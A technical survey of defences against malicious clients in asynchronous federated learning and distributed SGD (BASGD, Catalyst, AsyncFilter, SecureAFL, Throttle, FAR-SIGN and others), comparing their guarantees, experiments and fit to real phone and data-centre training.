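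Other groups got mixed results. Gao and colleagues tested 50 clients, ten of them malicious, with different data on each client. On CIFAR-10, BASGD's error rose from 29% to 42% under sign flipping and to 81% under Gaussian noise. BASGD had also failed in AFLGuard's tests. Large random values should have little effect on a median when most buffers are honest, so Gao and colleagues may have used fewer than the 21 buffers needed to tolerate ten attackers. With only five buffers of ten clients each, an average of 92% of the buffers would contain at least one attacker.

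### Catalyst: comparing updates from the same model version

BASGD still compares gradients that workers computed on different versions of the model. Catalyst, by Cox and colleagues, avoids this by waiting for 2f + 1 clients to train on the newest version. Each client may send only one update per version, so fast clients stay idle after reporting until the next version is ready.

The server then shortens unusually long updates, groups the updates by direction with a clustering algorithm, and averages the largest group. It still considers late updates if they come from one of the last few model versions. It clusters them with the earlier updates it kept from the same version, and adds the late updates that pass this filter to the next model.

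Late updates have little influence, though. Their weight is

(1 / versions late) × (number of late updates / number of clients) × learning rate

With 40 clients and the CIFAR-10 learning rate of 0.25, five updates that are one version late get a combined weight of about 0.03, compared with 1 for the fast group. The printed formula also subtracts the late clients' change to the model instead of adding it. That would undo what they had learned, so the subtraction is probably a misprint.

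Cox and colleagues assume that attackers can communicate arbitrarily fast and know when every other client will report. All f attackers can therefore be among the first 2f + 1 clients to reply. They give 2f + 1 as the minimum number of clients, but the server needs 3f + 1 clients to avoid waiting forever if the attackers stay silent.

In the main tests, 10 of the 40 clients were malicious. The table shows accuracy after a fixed training time, with and without attackers that multiplied their updates by −10. Some runs with Kardam and some with no defense broke down before the end.

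| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.1% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| Kardam | 92.0% | 36.0% | 64.8% | 10.1% |
| BASGD | 66.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 89.4% | 92.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% |

Catalyst did better under attack than without one, and so did BASGD on MNIST, probably because their settings changed too. With f = 0, Catalyst waited for only two updates and BASGD had a single buffer, which makes it ordinary asynchronous SGD. With f = 10, Catalyst waited for 21 updates and BASGD had 21 buffers. The results without an attack therefore can't be used to measure how much the protection hurts training. Gathering more updates seems to have helped training by itself at these learning rates.

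Catalyst also limited a backdoor on MNIST to 0.5% of triggered images, compared with 34.4% for BASGD and 12.7% for Kardam.

Clustering relies on honest clients sending similar updates. Suppose f = 10 and the first 21 clients to reply include all ten attackers, who send identical updates. If two of the 11 honest clients have unusual data and fall outside the main honest group, that group has nine members and the attackers' group has ten. A server that keeps the largest group would then average the attackers' updates. It could require a group of at least 11, but in this case no group would be that large. In the image tests, clients had different data and the honest updates were evidently still similar enough, but the attackers did not try to form a group of their own.

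### AsyncFilter: judging updates by their age group

AsyncFilter, by Kang and Li, filters the updates in FedBuff's buffer before the server averages them. In their tests, the server waited for 40 of 100 clients and accepted updates with a staleness below 20. AsyncFilter keeps a running average for each level of staleness and scores each update by its distance from the average for its level. It sorts the scores into three clusters. The server rejects the updates with the highest scores, accepts those with the lowest, and lets the middle cluster contribute later, because those updates may come from honest clients with unusual data. With two clusters instead of three, the filter rejected too many honest updates and accuracy fell.

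The table shows accuracy with 20 malicious clients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, FedBuff | CIFAR-10, AsyncFilter | CINIC-10, FedBuff | CINIC-10, AsyncFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 84.8% | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Gradient deviation | 70.3% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 49.2% |
| LIE | 52.0% | 60.2% | 26.3% | 53.2% |
| Min-Max | 84.7% | 83.8% | 17.3% | 56.8% |
| Min-Sum | 85.2% | 85.6% | 51.3% | 52.3% |

On CINIC-10, AsyncFilter did better under Min-Max than with no attack, so differences of about three points probably mean little. The gains of 27 to 40 points on the same dataset are real. With 40 malicious clients, AsyncFilter still reached 38.1% accuracy under gradient deviation and 34.5% under LIE, where FedBuff did about as well as guessing.

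Kang and Li prove that an attacker's expected score is higher than an honest client's, but only for attackers that reverse their true updates. LIE should be harder to detect, because with z below 1 its update is closer to the honest average than a typical honest update is and so should get a low score. LIE did serious damage to FedBuff on CIFAR-10, although Kang and Li argue that an update so close to the average can do little harm. AsyncFilter did help against LIE, possibly because the attackers averaged updates of all ages, which put their own updates off-centre within each age group. An attacker that knew the defence could instead aim for the centre of its own age group, but the experiments did not test this.

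Attackers could also exploit the staleness groups. Few honest updates have a staleness of, say, 17, so if colluding clients all reported with that staleness, they would largely determine the average that the server compares them with. AsyncFilter also does not limit how many of the first 40 updates come from attackers, so if all 20 malicious clients replied first, they would supply half of the batch.

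### SecureAFL: estimating the missing updates

SecureAFL, by Gao and colleagues, doesn't wait at all. When one client reports, the server estimates what all the others would have sent and takes the coordinate-wise median of the whole set. For a client k that last reported on an older model, the estimate is

estimated update = last update from k + H × (current model − old model)

H describes how quickly that client's gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Calculating it exactly would take too much computation, so the server approximates it from recent changes in the model and in the server's record of the client's updates.

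In the first section's example, the loss is x²/2, so H is 1. When C's late +1 arrives at x = −0.2, the server's estimates for A and B are both 1 + (−0.2 − 1) = −0.2. The median of −0.2, −0.2 and +1 is −0.2, which is the exact gradient.

Before taking the median, the server applies its Kardam-like filter, which rejects an arriving update that has changed too sharply. The cutoff is the 80th percentile of all measurements of this change so far. If those measurements stay roughly stable, the filter rejects about a fifth of updates even when nobody attacks. After a rejection, the server still updates the model, using only the estimates.

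The server counts each client once per step, however often it reports. The guarantee holds if fewer than (n − 1)/2 of the n clients are malicious, which allows up to 24 of 50. This is higher than the one-third limit because the server counts estimates as replies. The convergence proof therefore has to assume that the delays and the estimation errors are bounded.

By default, 20% of the clients were malicious. With SecureAFL, the error on CIFAR-10 was 23% without an attack and 29–35% under five untargeted attacks, and backdoors worked on 1–10% of triggered images. On Fashion-MNIST, the untargeted attacks raised the error from 12% to at most 18%. In the driving task, the error hardly changed. Zeno++ had a lower error than SecureAFL under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 (32% versus 35%).

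Gao and colleagues also removed one part at a time. These are the error rates on Fashion-MNIST:

| Version | No attack | Sign flipping | Min-Max | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SecureAFL | 12% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| Average instead of median | 12% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| No estimates | 17% | 20% | 87% | 90% |
| No filter | 16% | 19% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimates only | 41% | 66% | 45% | 63% |

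Without the filter, a median over 50 clients, 40 of them honest, surprisingly failed completely under Min-Max. The filter's large effect is also odd if it only excludes one of the 50 clients from a single step. The code may also keep rejected updates out of the records used for later estimates, but the printed algorithm does not.

### Can attackers steer the estimates?

An attacker can steer how the server estimates the attacker's update. For example, the earlier attacker that always sends x − 5 reports −4 at x = 1 and then goes silent. When the model reaches −0.2, the server's estimate for that client is −4 − 1.2 = −5.2, exactly what the attacker would have sent. The attack therefore continues while the attacker is silent, and only the median limits the damage.

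Estimates for honest clients are a bigger worry because they are extrapolated from old reports. Suppose the loss is x⁴/4, so the true gradient is x³. An honest client reports 1 at x = 1 and 0.512 at x = 0.8. The gradient fell by 0.488 while the model moved by 0.2, so H is 2.44. A straight line through these two reports reaches zero at x = 0.59. If most honest clients had the same history, the model would settle there instead of at 0 until fresh reports arrived.

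An attacker could cause this situation by flooding the server with updates. Every arrival triggers a step, even if the filter rejects it, so a client that sends 1,000 updates while the honest clients are computing makes the server take 1,000 steps based almost entirely on estimates. The "estimates only" row in the table suggests how much this could harm training. Nobody tested this attack, and in the experiments the server picked a random client at each step.

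The measured estimates were rough even under ordinary conditions. On Fashion-MNIST, their average error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% near the end, compared with 100% for an estimate of zero.

### FedHAN and Belisa: other signals

*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each client's update with the global update from the round in which that client started. It keeps the latest update from every client and changes the model after K new ones have arrived. If the differences split into clusters or include outliers, it labels the cluster with the largest average difference malicious. It then goes back several rounds and rebuilds the model without the clients in that cluster, using estimates like SecureAFL's and some fresh work from honest clients.

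Rolling back the model matters because detection may come too late to prevent damage. But attackers misclassified as honest still contribute to the rebuilt model. In the detection tests, ten of 50 clients were malicious. FedHAN classified every client correctly on all three datasets under the trim attack, which is crafted to attack robust averages. Its detection accuracy was 87–91% for backdoors and 82–90% for label flipping.

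According to the paper's text, FedHAN missed 15% of backdoor attackers on MNIST and flagged 5% of honest clients, but the table has these two rates the other way round. The text is more plausible, because the table also gives a competing method 75% accuracy and a 78% false positive rate, which are impossible together when 40 of 50 clients are honest. If the table's columns are swapped throughout, FedHAN missed 31% of label-flipping attackers on CIFAR-10 and flagged 14% of honest clients.

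*Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Belisa, which looks at how each client's model represents data internally. It measures how these representations differ from those of a reference model trained on public data, then clusters the differences to find malicious models. Models from two honest clients can have quite different parameters and still represent an image similarly, so this method may work better with unusual data. Belisa needs public data that suits the task, which is easier to get than users' private data.

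Shen and colleagues report that, across six datasets and five attacks, Belisa's average test error under attack was 0.42 times that of other methods, and its aggregation was 12.3 times as fast. They call Belisa the first Byzantine-robust framework for asynchronous federated learning, although Kardam, Zeno++ and several others are older.

### How much waiting comes back?

In the main tests, Catalyst waited for 21 of 40 clients and AsyncFilter for 40 of 100. BASGD needed at least 10 or 15 gradients from 30 workers, FedHAN's main accuracy tests combined 20 updates at a time from a population of 1,000, and SecureAFL needed only one update. Only Catalyst requires the updates to come from the newest model version, which prevents a few fast clients from completing a step by reporting repeatedly.

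Waiting for part of the group doesn't have to slow training much. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) considers n equally powerful workers, with at most a share p idle at any moment. If p is below 0.4, waiting for the first m workers takes the optimal time, up to a constant factor, for any m from n/5 to (1 − 2p)n. With 40 workers and p = 0.1, that range is 8 to 32, which includes Catalyst's 21. *Ringleader ASGD* (2025) reports that earlier asynchronous methods were slower in theory than the best synchronous one, even when all workers had the same data.

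These results measure training time, and a model can train quickly while ignoring the same slow workers at every step. Catalyst's tests are also a mild check for this problem, because client speeds varied far less than they did among the phones at Meta. Training times in the tests had a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so the slowest of 40 clients would typically need a little over 140 seconds.

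Defenses that wait for several updates can also conflict with some privacy protections. Nguyen and colleagues describe how the server in FedBuff can add each update to a running sum inside protected hardware, without ever looking at individual updates. Catalyst, AsyncFilter and SecureAFL must examine updates one by one. SecureAFL also keeps a history for every client, which would take about 12 terabytes for 1,000 clients and a model with a billion parameters, assuming three stored changes per client. BASGD needs only the average of each buffer, so it would be the easiest to combine with such protection.

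### What happens to a slow worker with unusual data

An honest worker is rarely rejected just for being slow. AsyncFilter compares its update with equally stale ones, Catalyst compares it with updates from the same version, and SecureAFL still counts the worker in the aggregation while it is absent. In BASGD, the worker's gradient may be only one of many in the same buffer. However, Catalyst ignores a worker that falls more than a few versions behind.

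Honest workers with unusual data are harder to accommodate. Of 15 honest workers, suppose 12 send +1 and three send −2, so the average is 0.4. If those three share one of BASGD's five buffers, that buffer holds −2 and the median is +1, the same as without them. If they are in three different buffers, each of those buffers averages 0 and the median is 0. Their influence therefore depends on how the server happened to number the workers. Mixing workers' updates before taking the median still helps on average, and *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* notes that synchronous methods average small groups for the same reason.

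AsyncFilter always produces a cluster with the highest scores, so it rejects at least one client's update in every round, even when there is no attack. When Kang and Li split Fashion-MNIST so that clients had extremely different data, AsyncFilter raised accuracy under the gradient deviation attack from 10% to 30.7%, but under the LIE and Min-Sum attacks accuracy was three to five percentage points lower than with no defence.

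FedHAN excludes slow clients with unusual data more directly. When a client is absent, FedHAN uses its stored update only if that update points in nearly the same direction as the latest arrivals. A slow client whose data move the model in a different direction fails this test, even if nobody suspects it of an attack.

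## What can be guaranteed if attackers are counted by their updates?

Dahan and Levy proved that training can converge to the best possible model if attackers send fewer than half of the updates at every stage. Their proof assumes that the loss is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the best one, that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, and that delays don't vary too much. The server cannot check whether attackers stay within the limit on their updates. Two methods from 2026 drop that limit but need other assumptions.

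### Two workers in ten, 60% of the updates

Suppose eight honest workers deliver 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 updates a minute, 16 in total, and two attackers deliver 12 each. The attackers are 20% of the workers but send 60% of the updates (24 of every 40). If honest workers send +1 and the attackers send −1, the average update under plain asynchronous SGD is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training increases the loss.

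Dahan and Levy assume that, at any point in training, attackers have sent at most a fraction λ of the updates so far, where λ is below 1/2. The example breaks this assumption. The assumption would hold if each attacker sent fewer than eight updates a minute and spread them out.

### Giving each worker a weight

Whenever a message arrives, the server combines the latest message from each worker, weighted by how many messages that worker has sent, and takes a step.

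A weighted version of an existing rule treats a worker with weight 5 as five workers that sent the same message. The weighted median sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of weights passes half the total weight. The weighted geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the messages.

Dahan and Levy call a rule weighted robust if, whenever honest workers hold at least 1 − λ of the weight,

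average squared error ≤ c × ρ²

The error is the distance between the rule's output and the weighted average of the honest messages. ρ² measures how far honest messages typically lie from that average, and c depends on λ. For both weighted medians,

c = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))²

This is 1.3 at λ = 0.1, 9 at λ = 0.4 and 650 at λ = 0.49. It is still 1 at λ = 0, because a median differs from the average even if everyone is honest.

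To fix this, Dahan and Levy add a trimming step. The server computes a weighted median, keeps the closest messages that together hold 1 − λ of the total weight, and takes their weighted average. Suppose λ is 0.2, two honest workers with weights 5 and 3 send +1 and +1.2, and an attacker with weight 2 sends −59. The weighted median is +1, so the server keeps the two honest messages. Their weighted average is 1.075.

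With trimming, c shrinks to zero along with λ, but the proof multiplies λ by a large factor. It gives c = 60λ(1 + c₀), where c₀ is the plain median's constant. This is smaller than c₀ only when attackers send less than about 0.8% of the updates. At λ = 0.1, it is 13.6, compared with 1.3 for the plain median. These are upper limits, so trimming may do better in practice.

Weighting by update counts can also make the median less robust. Suppose the two attackers in the ten-worker example send −59. The ordinary median of the ten stored messages is +1, because eight of them are honest, but the weighted median is −59, because the attackers hold 60% of the weight. If instead six of the ten workers are attackers but send only 10% of the updates, the ordinary median is −59 and the weighted median is +1. Weighting by counts protects the model better only when attackers report less often than the average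 worker.

### Why a worker's count should matter

Dahan and Levy's method weights workers by their update counts because a worker's message becomes more accurate with every report. An honest worker that has reported many times should therefore get more weight.

The messages use a form of momentum that corrects for the age of old gradients. The worker computes two gradients on each new sample, one at the new model and one at the model it read before:

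new message = new gradient + (1 − β) × (old message − gradient at the old model)

For the loss x²/2, suppose a worker last sent +1 at x = 1 and now reads x = 0.4. The formula gives 0.4 + (1 − β)(1 − 1) = 0.4, which is the correct gradient whatever the value of β. Ordinary momentum that keeps 90% of the old message would give 0.94.

Random noise averages out if β is 1/s, where s is the number of reports so far. If each sample shifts the gradient by a random amount that is the same at both models, the error in the message is the average of all s shifts. After 100 reports, the typical error is a tenth of its initial size. Weighting the honest messages by their counts then makes the combined error as small as if one machine had processed all the honest samples.

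The method also applies momentum to the model itself. Workers receive a weighted average of all the server's past positions, in which the t-th position has weight t. If the allowed region has diameter D, then at update t this average has moved by at most 4Dτ/t over the last τ updates. After 10,000 updates, it moves by at most 1.6% of D during a delay of 40 updates. This limit shrinks as t grows, so stale gradients become less harmful as training continues.

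### The convergence rate, and what "optimal" means

After T updates, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

(G·D + L·D²·μ·√(1 + c))/T + D·σ·√(1 + c·n)/√T

G is the length of the gradient at the best model, which may lie on the edge of the region. L is the Lipschitz coefficient, μ is the longest delay averaged over time, and n is the number of workers. The noise σ also grows with the ratio between a worker's longest and shortest delays. The whole bound shrinks to zero as T grows, and the number of parameters does not appear in it explicitly. The guarantees for Kardam, Zeno++, AFLGuard and BASGD all leave a lasting error.

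Attackers still slow training. With 17 workers, λ = 0.4 and the weighted median, 1 + c·n is 154, so reaching a given value of the second term takes 154 times as many updates as it would with trimming and no attackers.

Dahan and Levy call the rate optimal based on two comparisons. With trimming and no attackers, it matches the best possible rate for asynchronous SGD. When there are attackers and workers report in strict rotation, it matches the rate they had already proved for synchronous training. They do not prove that every asynchronous method must be at least this slow when attackers are present.

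### The experiments fit the method well

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, weighted rules gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones under label flipping and sign flipping. Eight of the 17 workers were attackers, and some honest workers sent updates far more often than others. If the nine honest workers are numbered 1 to 9, the fastest sent 28% of the honest updates and the slowest 0.4%.

That set-up favours weighting. The attackers were 47% of the workers, a share for which the median's constant c is 81, but they sent a smaller share of the updates. In some tests, that share was below even the stated 40%. Otsuka and colleagues, who reused the code, found that it rounds 40% down to one attacker's update in every three, for which c is 4. None of the original experiments included fast attackers holding a majority of the weight.

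The special momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both generally beat plain SGD. But the experiments fixed β at 0.25 instead of using 1/s. With a fixed β, messages stop becoming more accurate after a few reports, so the statistical argument for weighting no longer applies. Fast workers' messages are still fresher, which may be why weighting helped.

### Can the server know or enforce the attackers' share?

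The server needs a value for λ to decide how much to trim, but it cannot measure λ because it cannot identify the malicious workers.

A limit on each worker would enforce a limit on the attackers' total. If the server accepted at most a fifth of its updates from any one worker, the two attackers in the example could supply at most 40%. But this brings back the count of attackers that the new measure was meant to replace. Three attackers, or two with an extra account, could supply 60%. With up to four attackers among ten workers, each worker's limit would have to be below 12.5%, and the server would start rejecting updates from honest workers that are simply fast. (Kardam's frequency filter is a much stricter limit of this kind.)

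Attackers can also do harm while staying below the limit. Suppose honest workers send 10,000 updates, and then attackers send 6,666 in a row before any honest worker reports again. The attackers' share of updates never exceeds 40%, so the weighted median stays within the range of the honest messages. But the honest messages don't change during this run, and each attacker update triggers another step in the same direction.

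Suppose the loss is x²/2 and the model is at x = 0.01, so that every stored honest message is about +0.01. With the largest learning rate the theorem allows for a run of 20,000 updates, and a wide enough region, this burst would move the model to about −3.6 and raise the loss from 0.00005 to more than 6.

The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a worker's longest delay is at most a fixed multiple of its shortest. The burst makes honest workers' delays hundreds of times longer than usual, which would make the bound very large. Dahan and Levy acknowledge that concentrated attacks can do considerable damage, partly by delaying honest updates, but their simulations spread the attackers' updates out.

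### Throttle: making repeated updates count less

Throttle, the method of Otsuka and colleagues, shrinks the weight of a worker's gradients by a factor of q with each additional gradient the worker sends in a round. It needs neither of Dahan and Levy's limits.

When every worker has replied at least once, the server sends the current model to all of them and discards any gradients still being computed. The workers' first replies in the next round are therefore all based on the same model, as in synchronous training, so it is reasonable to compare them.

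The server applies each of these replies as it arrives, after limiting the reply's distance from a reference point, such as the average of the previous round's first replies. This reference is the extra information that makes robust one-at-a-time processing possible. Later replies from the same worker have no reference, so the server only caps their length.

For any smooth loss, the average squared gradient shrinks at a rate of 1/√T down to an error that remains, where T is the total weight of the steps taken. As q grows, the method approaches synchronous training. With no attackers and q close to 1, it converges at a similar rate to ordinary asynchronous SGD.

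The guarantee's weak point is the lasting error, as the earlier example with five attackers among 25 workers showed. With the proof's constants, q has to be about 20 in that example for the guarantee to be meaningful, whereas the experiments used 1.1 and 1.5. At 20, all of a worker's repeated gradients in a round would together count for only about 1.3 times as much as its first, so training would be nearly synchronous.

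They also capped repeated gradients at a length of 1, which is shorter than many honest gradients, although the theorem requires a cap that does not shorten honest ones. First replies could be up to 100 away from the reference, but the flooding attackers sent vectors of length 10, so that limit probably had little effect, and the protection came from the short cap and the falling weights.

### FAR-SIGN: sending slopes instead of gradients

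*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a different way to limit what a message can do. In its method, FAR-SIGN, a worker sends the slope of the loss along a direction that the server already knows. If the gradient is (3, −1) and the direction is (1, 2), the slope is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. A worker that cannot compute gradients can estimate the slope by measuring the loss a short distance forward and backward along that direction.

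The server keeps a running average for each combination of worker and direction. When a slope arrives, the server does the following:

1. It moves the model one fixed step along that direction, downhill according to the sign of the running average.
2. It adds the new slope to the average.

An attacker that reports −59 therefore moves the model no further than one that reports −1.

Averaging before taking the sign matters because noise can make the wrong sign more common. If a slope of +0.2 appears as −1 in 60% of samples and +2 in the other 40%, most samples have the wrong sign, but their average is correct. The model's steps shrink faster than the weight given to new slopes, so the averages can catch up as the model changes.

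The condition on attackers is that, for every possible gradient, the absolute values of the slopes along the honest workers' directions must add up to more than those along the attackers' directions. If each worker covers every parameter separately, this holds whenever fewer than half of the workers are malicious.

The other extreme is one direction per worker, which needs little memory. The paper gives an example with two parameters, one attacker and four workers, using the directions (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (−2, 1). The method does not scale to neural networks. With d parameters, for any d − 1 workers there is some gradient that none of them can detect, and more than 2f others must be able to detect it. The system therefore needs at least d + 2f workers, which is over a million for a model with a million parameters. Covering every parameter avoids this, but the server must then store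 a full-length average for each worker.

Paul and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero with probability 1, with no lasting error and without clean data. After T updates, the average gradient has fallen in proportion to 1/T^(1/4 − ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. If workers only measure losses, the exponent is 1/6 − ε, or 1/2 − ε if both loss measurements share the same noise. But the constants are huge. The bound with exponent 1/4 − ε includes a factor of N·m^1.5 for N workers with m directions each, which is about a billion for the network in the experiments. Ignoring the remaining constant, that bound would not fall to 1 until after 10³⁶ updates.

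The printed algorithm also assumes that all workers are equally likely to report next. With the ten workers from the example, 60% of the steps would follow the attackers' signs, and training would increase the loss. Paul and colleagues suggest dividing each worker's step by the probability that it reports. This would restore equal influence among workers, but the server would have to estimate those probabilities, and an attacker could report rarely to get a large weight and then send many updates in quick succession.

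The experiment used 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, to train a small network on MNIST from loss measurements alone. FAR-SIGN reached 86–89% accuracy under four attacks and 89.6% without one. Most competing methods were only slightly less accurate, but FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, while the fastest competitor in each test took 205 to 266 seconds. Part of this gap arises because FAR-SIGN changes only 64 parameters per step, which takes less computation than rebuilding a full gradient, as the others do. Workers were chosen uniformly at random and always used the current model, so the test included neither stale updates nor flooding.

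### The three guarantees compared

| | Weighted aggregation | Throttle | FAR-SIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers tolerated | Under half of the updates at every stage | Under half of the workers, if all keep replying | Under half of the workers, if each covers every parameter |
| Reporting and delays | Each worker's delays stay within a fixed multiple of its shortest | No limit on staleness, but a round waits for every worker | Equally frequent reports (or corrected weights), with rare long delays |
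| Data | Same distribution | Same distribution | Same distribution |
| Loss | Convex, on a bounded region | Smooth, with bounded gradients | Smooth, and growing without limit far from the centre |
| What shrinks, and how fast | Excess loss, as 1/√T | Squared gradient, as 1/√T | Gradient, as 1/T^(1/4 − ε) |
| Lasting error | None | From noise, and from attackers in proportion to (f/(q − 1))² | None |

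The three rates are more similar than they appear, because a gradient that shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) has a square that shrinks as 1/√T. None of these results contradicts the impossibility theorem, because each method either limits the influence of a flooding worker or assumes that flooding is bounded.

### What happens when workers hold different data

None of the three guarantees applies when workers hold different data, and the methods then have different target models. Suppose the example has only its eight honest workers, their losses are equally curved, and the best model is x = 8 for the fastest worker's data and x = 0 for everyone else's. Weighting the workers equally gives x = 1. Dahan and Levy's definition weights workers by their updates, and the fastest worker sends a quarter of them, so the target is x = 2. FAR-SIGN ends at x = 0, because seven workers outvote one regardless of the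 size of the disagreement.

*Ringleader ASGD* describes the pull towards fast workers' data as a basic flaw of asynchronous SGD, even without attackers. *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD* (2026) removes this pull by shrinking each worker's steps in proportion to its speed. This lengthens the main part of the training time, which then depends on the ordinary average of the workers' computing times instead of the smaller harmonic mean. For the eight honest workers, the increase is 27%. If seven workers took a minute each and one took 100 minutes, that part would be almost twelve times as long.

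Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that when some workers are attackers, differences between workers' data leave an error that robust aggregation cannot avoid. Momentum reduces only the part of the error caused by random noise, so ρ, as Dahan and Levy define it, would stop shrinking. At λ = 0.4, the weighted median could typically be off by up to 3ρ.

### Does limiting fast workers punish honest ones?

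Throttle did not slow training in tests without attackers. Otsuka and colleagues gave each method 32,000 gradients from 40 workers on a least-squares problem, with all data shared among the workers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used plain averages instead of the robust rules.

| Method | Excess loss near the end (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 7.1 |
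| Asynchronous SGD | 137 |
| Synchronous SGD | 3,460 |
| BASGD | 8,890 |
| Dahan and Levy's method | 18,200 |

Otsuka and colleagues explain that Throttle allows a larger learning rate. They write that q = 1.1 finished best, but these figures contradict that. They also slowed one worker by making it sleep for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, and Throttle was barely affected. But that worker still delivered 1.7% of the gradients, compared with an equal share of 2.5%, so it was not very slow by the measure that matters here.

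A genuinely slow worker would waste much of the other workers' computation. With q = 1.5, a worker's first eight repeated gradients carry 96% of the total weight its repeats can have in a round. If the slowest worker takes 100 times as long as a fast one, about 90 of the fast worker's 100 gradients per round have almost no effect on the model. When all workers hold the same data, this wastes only computing time. If the fast worker has unusual data, the limit also reduces how much the model learns from that data. With a small q, though, a fast worker can still have many times the influence of a slow one.

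## How closely do the tests match the systems that train asynchronously today?

The tests use realistic amounts of staleness for training on phones, but are otherwise little like a large phone network. They also leave out large language models, which developers increasingly train asynchronously on their own machines.

### Which companies still train on phones?

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta have all run federated learning in production. Only Meta's system, Papaya, could train asynchronously when Huba and colleagues described it in 2021. *Green Federated Learning* (2023) describes a later production system built on Papaya, with FedBuff as its asynchronous mode. Little public information has appeared since then. *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta* (Aketi and Srinivas, 2025) mentions internal uses of federated technology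 but gives no staleness figures. Meta also uses the Papaya name for a system that collects statistics from phones, which *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* distinguishes from model training.

Google has stopped using phones to compute gradients for some Gboard models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which is in production. Phones upload encrypted training data, and enclaves on Google's servers train the models. All the uploads arrive before training starts, so no phone sends a stale gradient. A malicious phone can still upload false data, but it can't craft an update or choose when it takes effect.

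In Papaya, anyone who can alter the app on a phone could send a malicious update. The server assigns available phones to tasks at random, but each phone keeps its own record of how often it has taken part, so an altered app could volunteer constantly. If there are places for 1,300 phones to train at once, an attacker might hold 13 of them (1%). If the attacker's phones reply ten times as fast as the others and rejoin immediately, they supply about 9% of the updates.

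### How stale are the updates from phones?

Two settings determine the average staleness in a buffered system:

average staleness ≈ (phones training at once) / (updates per model change)

During an average phone's training time, the server receives about as many updates as there are phones training, so an update's average staleness, in model versions, is about the number of phones training divided by the buffer size. Huba and colleagues trained on up to 1,300 phones at once with a buffer of 100 in some tests, which gives an average staleness of about 13. They recommend a buffer of 10–30% of the number of phones training, which gives about 3 to 10.

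Nguyen and colleagues recorded delays in production with 1,000 phones training at once and a buffer of 100, so the average staleness should have been about 10. The delays roughly followed the right-hand half of a bell curve. If staleness had the same shape, about 1% of updates were staler than 32.

The delays in the tests of AFLGuard and SecureAFL therefore cover a realistic range. How the delays are distributed may also matter. In simulations without attackers, FedBuff reduced client trips 3.3-fold when delays followed a bell curve and 4.7-fold when all delays up to a maximum were equally likely.

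*Federated Learning* (2019) warned that phones could be delayed for hours or days, or without limit. Besides its limit on staleness, Papaya stops phones that train for more than four minutes, so it doesn't face the unlimited delays of the impossibility theorem. However, this also excludes honest phones that are too slow.

### Most phones never report twice

Huba and colleagues compared models after one million updates from a population of nearly 100 million phones, so at most about 1% of the phones can have contributed. Kardam, SecureAFL and Dahan and Levy's method rely on a worker's earlier reports, and here they would have almost none to use. This problem doesn't show up in the published tests because they mostly use tens or hundreds of workers that each report many times. Zeno++, AFLGuard and AsyncFilter don't need a history for each worker, so they would be easier to use on phones.

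Model size is less of a mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues write that Meta's federated models typically have fewer than ten million parameters, which is not far from the size of the image networks in many of the tests.

The share of attackers that tests usually assume is harder to justify. Tests often make 20% of clients malicious, but in Papaya an attacker would have to hold 260 of 1,300 places at any moment to reach that share. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning. With more realistic participation and more varied clients, the effects of poisoned updates faded sooner, and adding more poison did not reliably strengthen the attack. One backdoor worked well on a dataset of shopping records, but it would be hard to hide because accuracy on clean data collapsed at the same time. These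 results concern federated learning in general, and an attacker that exploits staleness might do better.

### Large models with delayed updates

Waiting also wastes time when a company trains a large model in its own data centres. One method divides the model's layers among several machines. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) studies this method with gradients that arrive one step late, and tests several corrections on a model with 360 million parameters. With some optimizers, training became highly unstable when it started synchronously and switched to delayed updates later, although this should make it more stable.

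In DiLoCo, groups of chips train separate copies of the model for a phase of many steps before combining their changes. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) avoids waiting for the network by combining each group's newest change with the other groups' changes from the previous phase. *LACCO* (2026) warns that applying all the changes one phase late can harm convergence, and that the eager version lets the copies drift apart.

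Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets the groups, called learners, run at different speeds. The researchers trained models of up to nine billion parameters with eight learners. At each step, a central server combines the learners' updates to one of the model's 24 pieces, and the learners receive the result about two steps later. In a test with two types of chip, the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added variation. By comparison, training times on Meta's phones differed more than a hundredfold.

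The server can proceed with a report from just one learner, and a median then has no other reports to compare it with. Even without an attack, allowing this lowered average scores from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests, compared with waiting for all eight learners. A short extra wait let more learners join and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

Each learner reports how many tokens (pieces of text) it has processed and how many steps it has taken. The server then calculates

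learner's weight = (number of tokens)² / (number of steps)

A compromised learner that reported ten times its true number of tokens would get 100 times its normal weight, or 93% of the total weight if there were seven other equal learners. All the learners ran on Google's own chips, so an outsider would first have to break into a learner.

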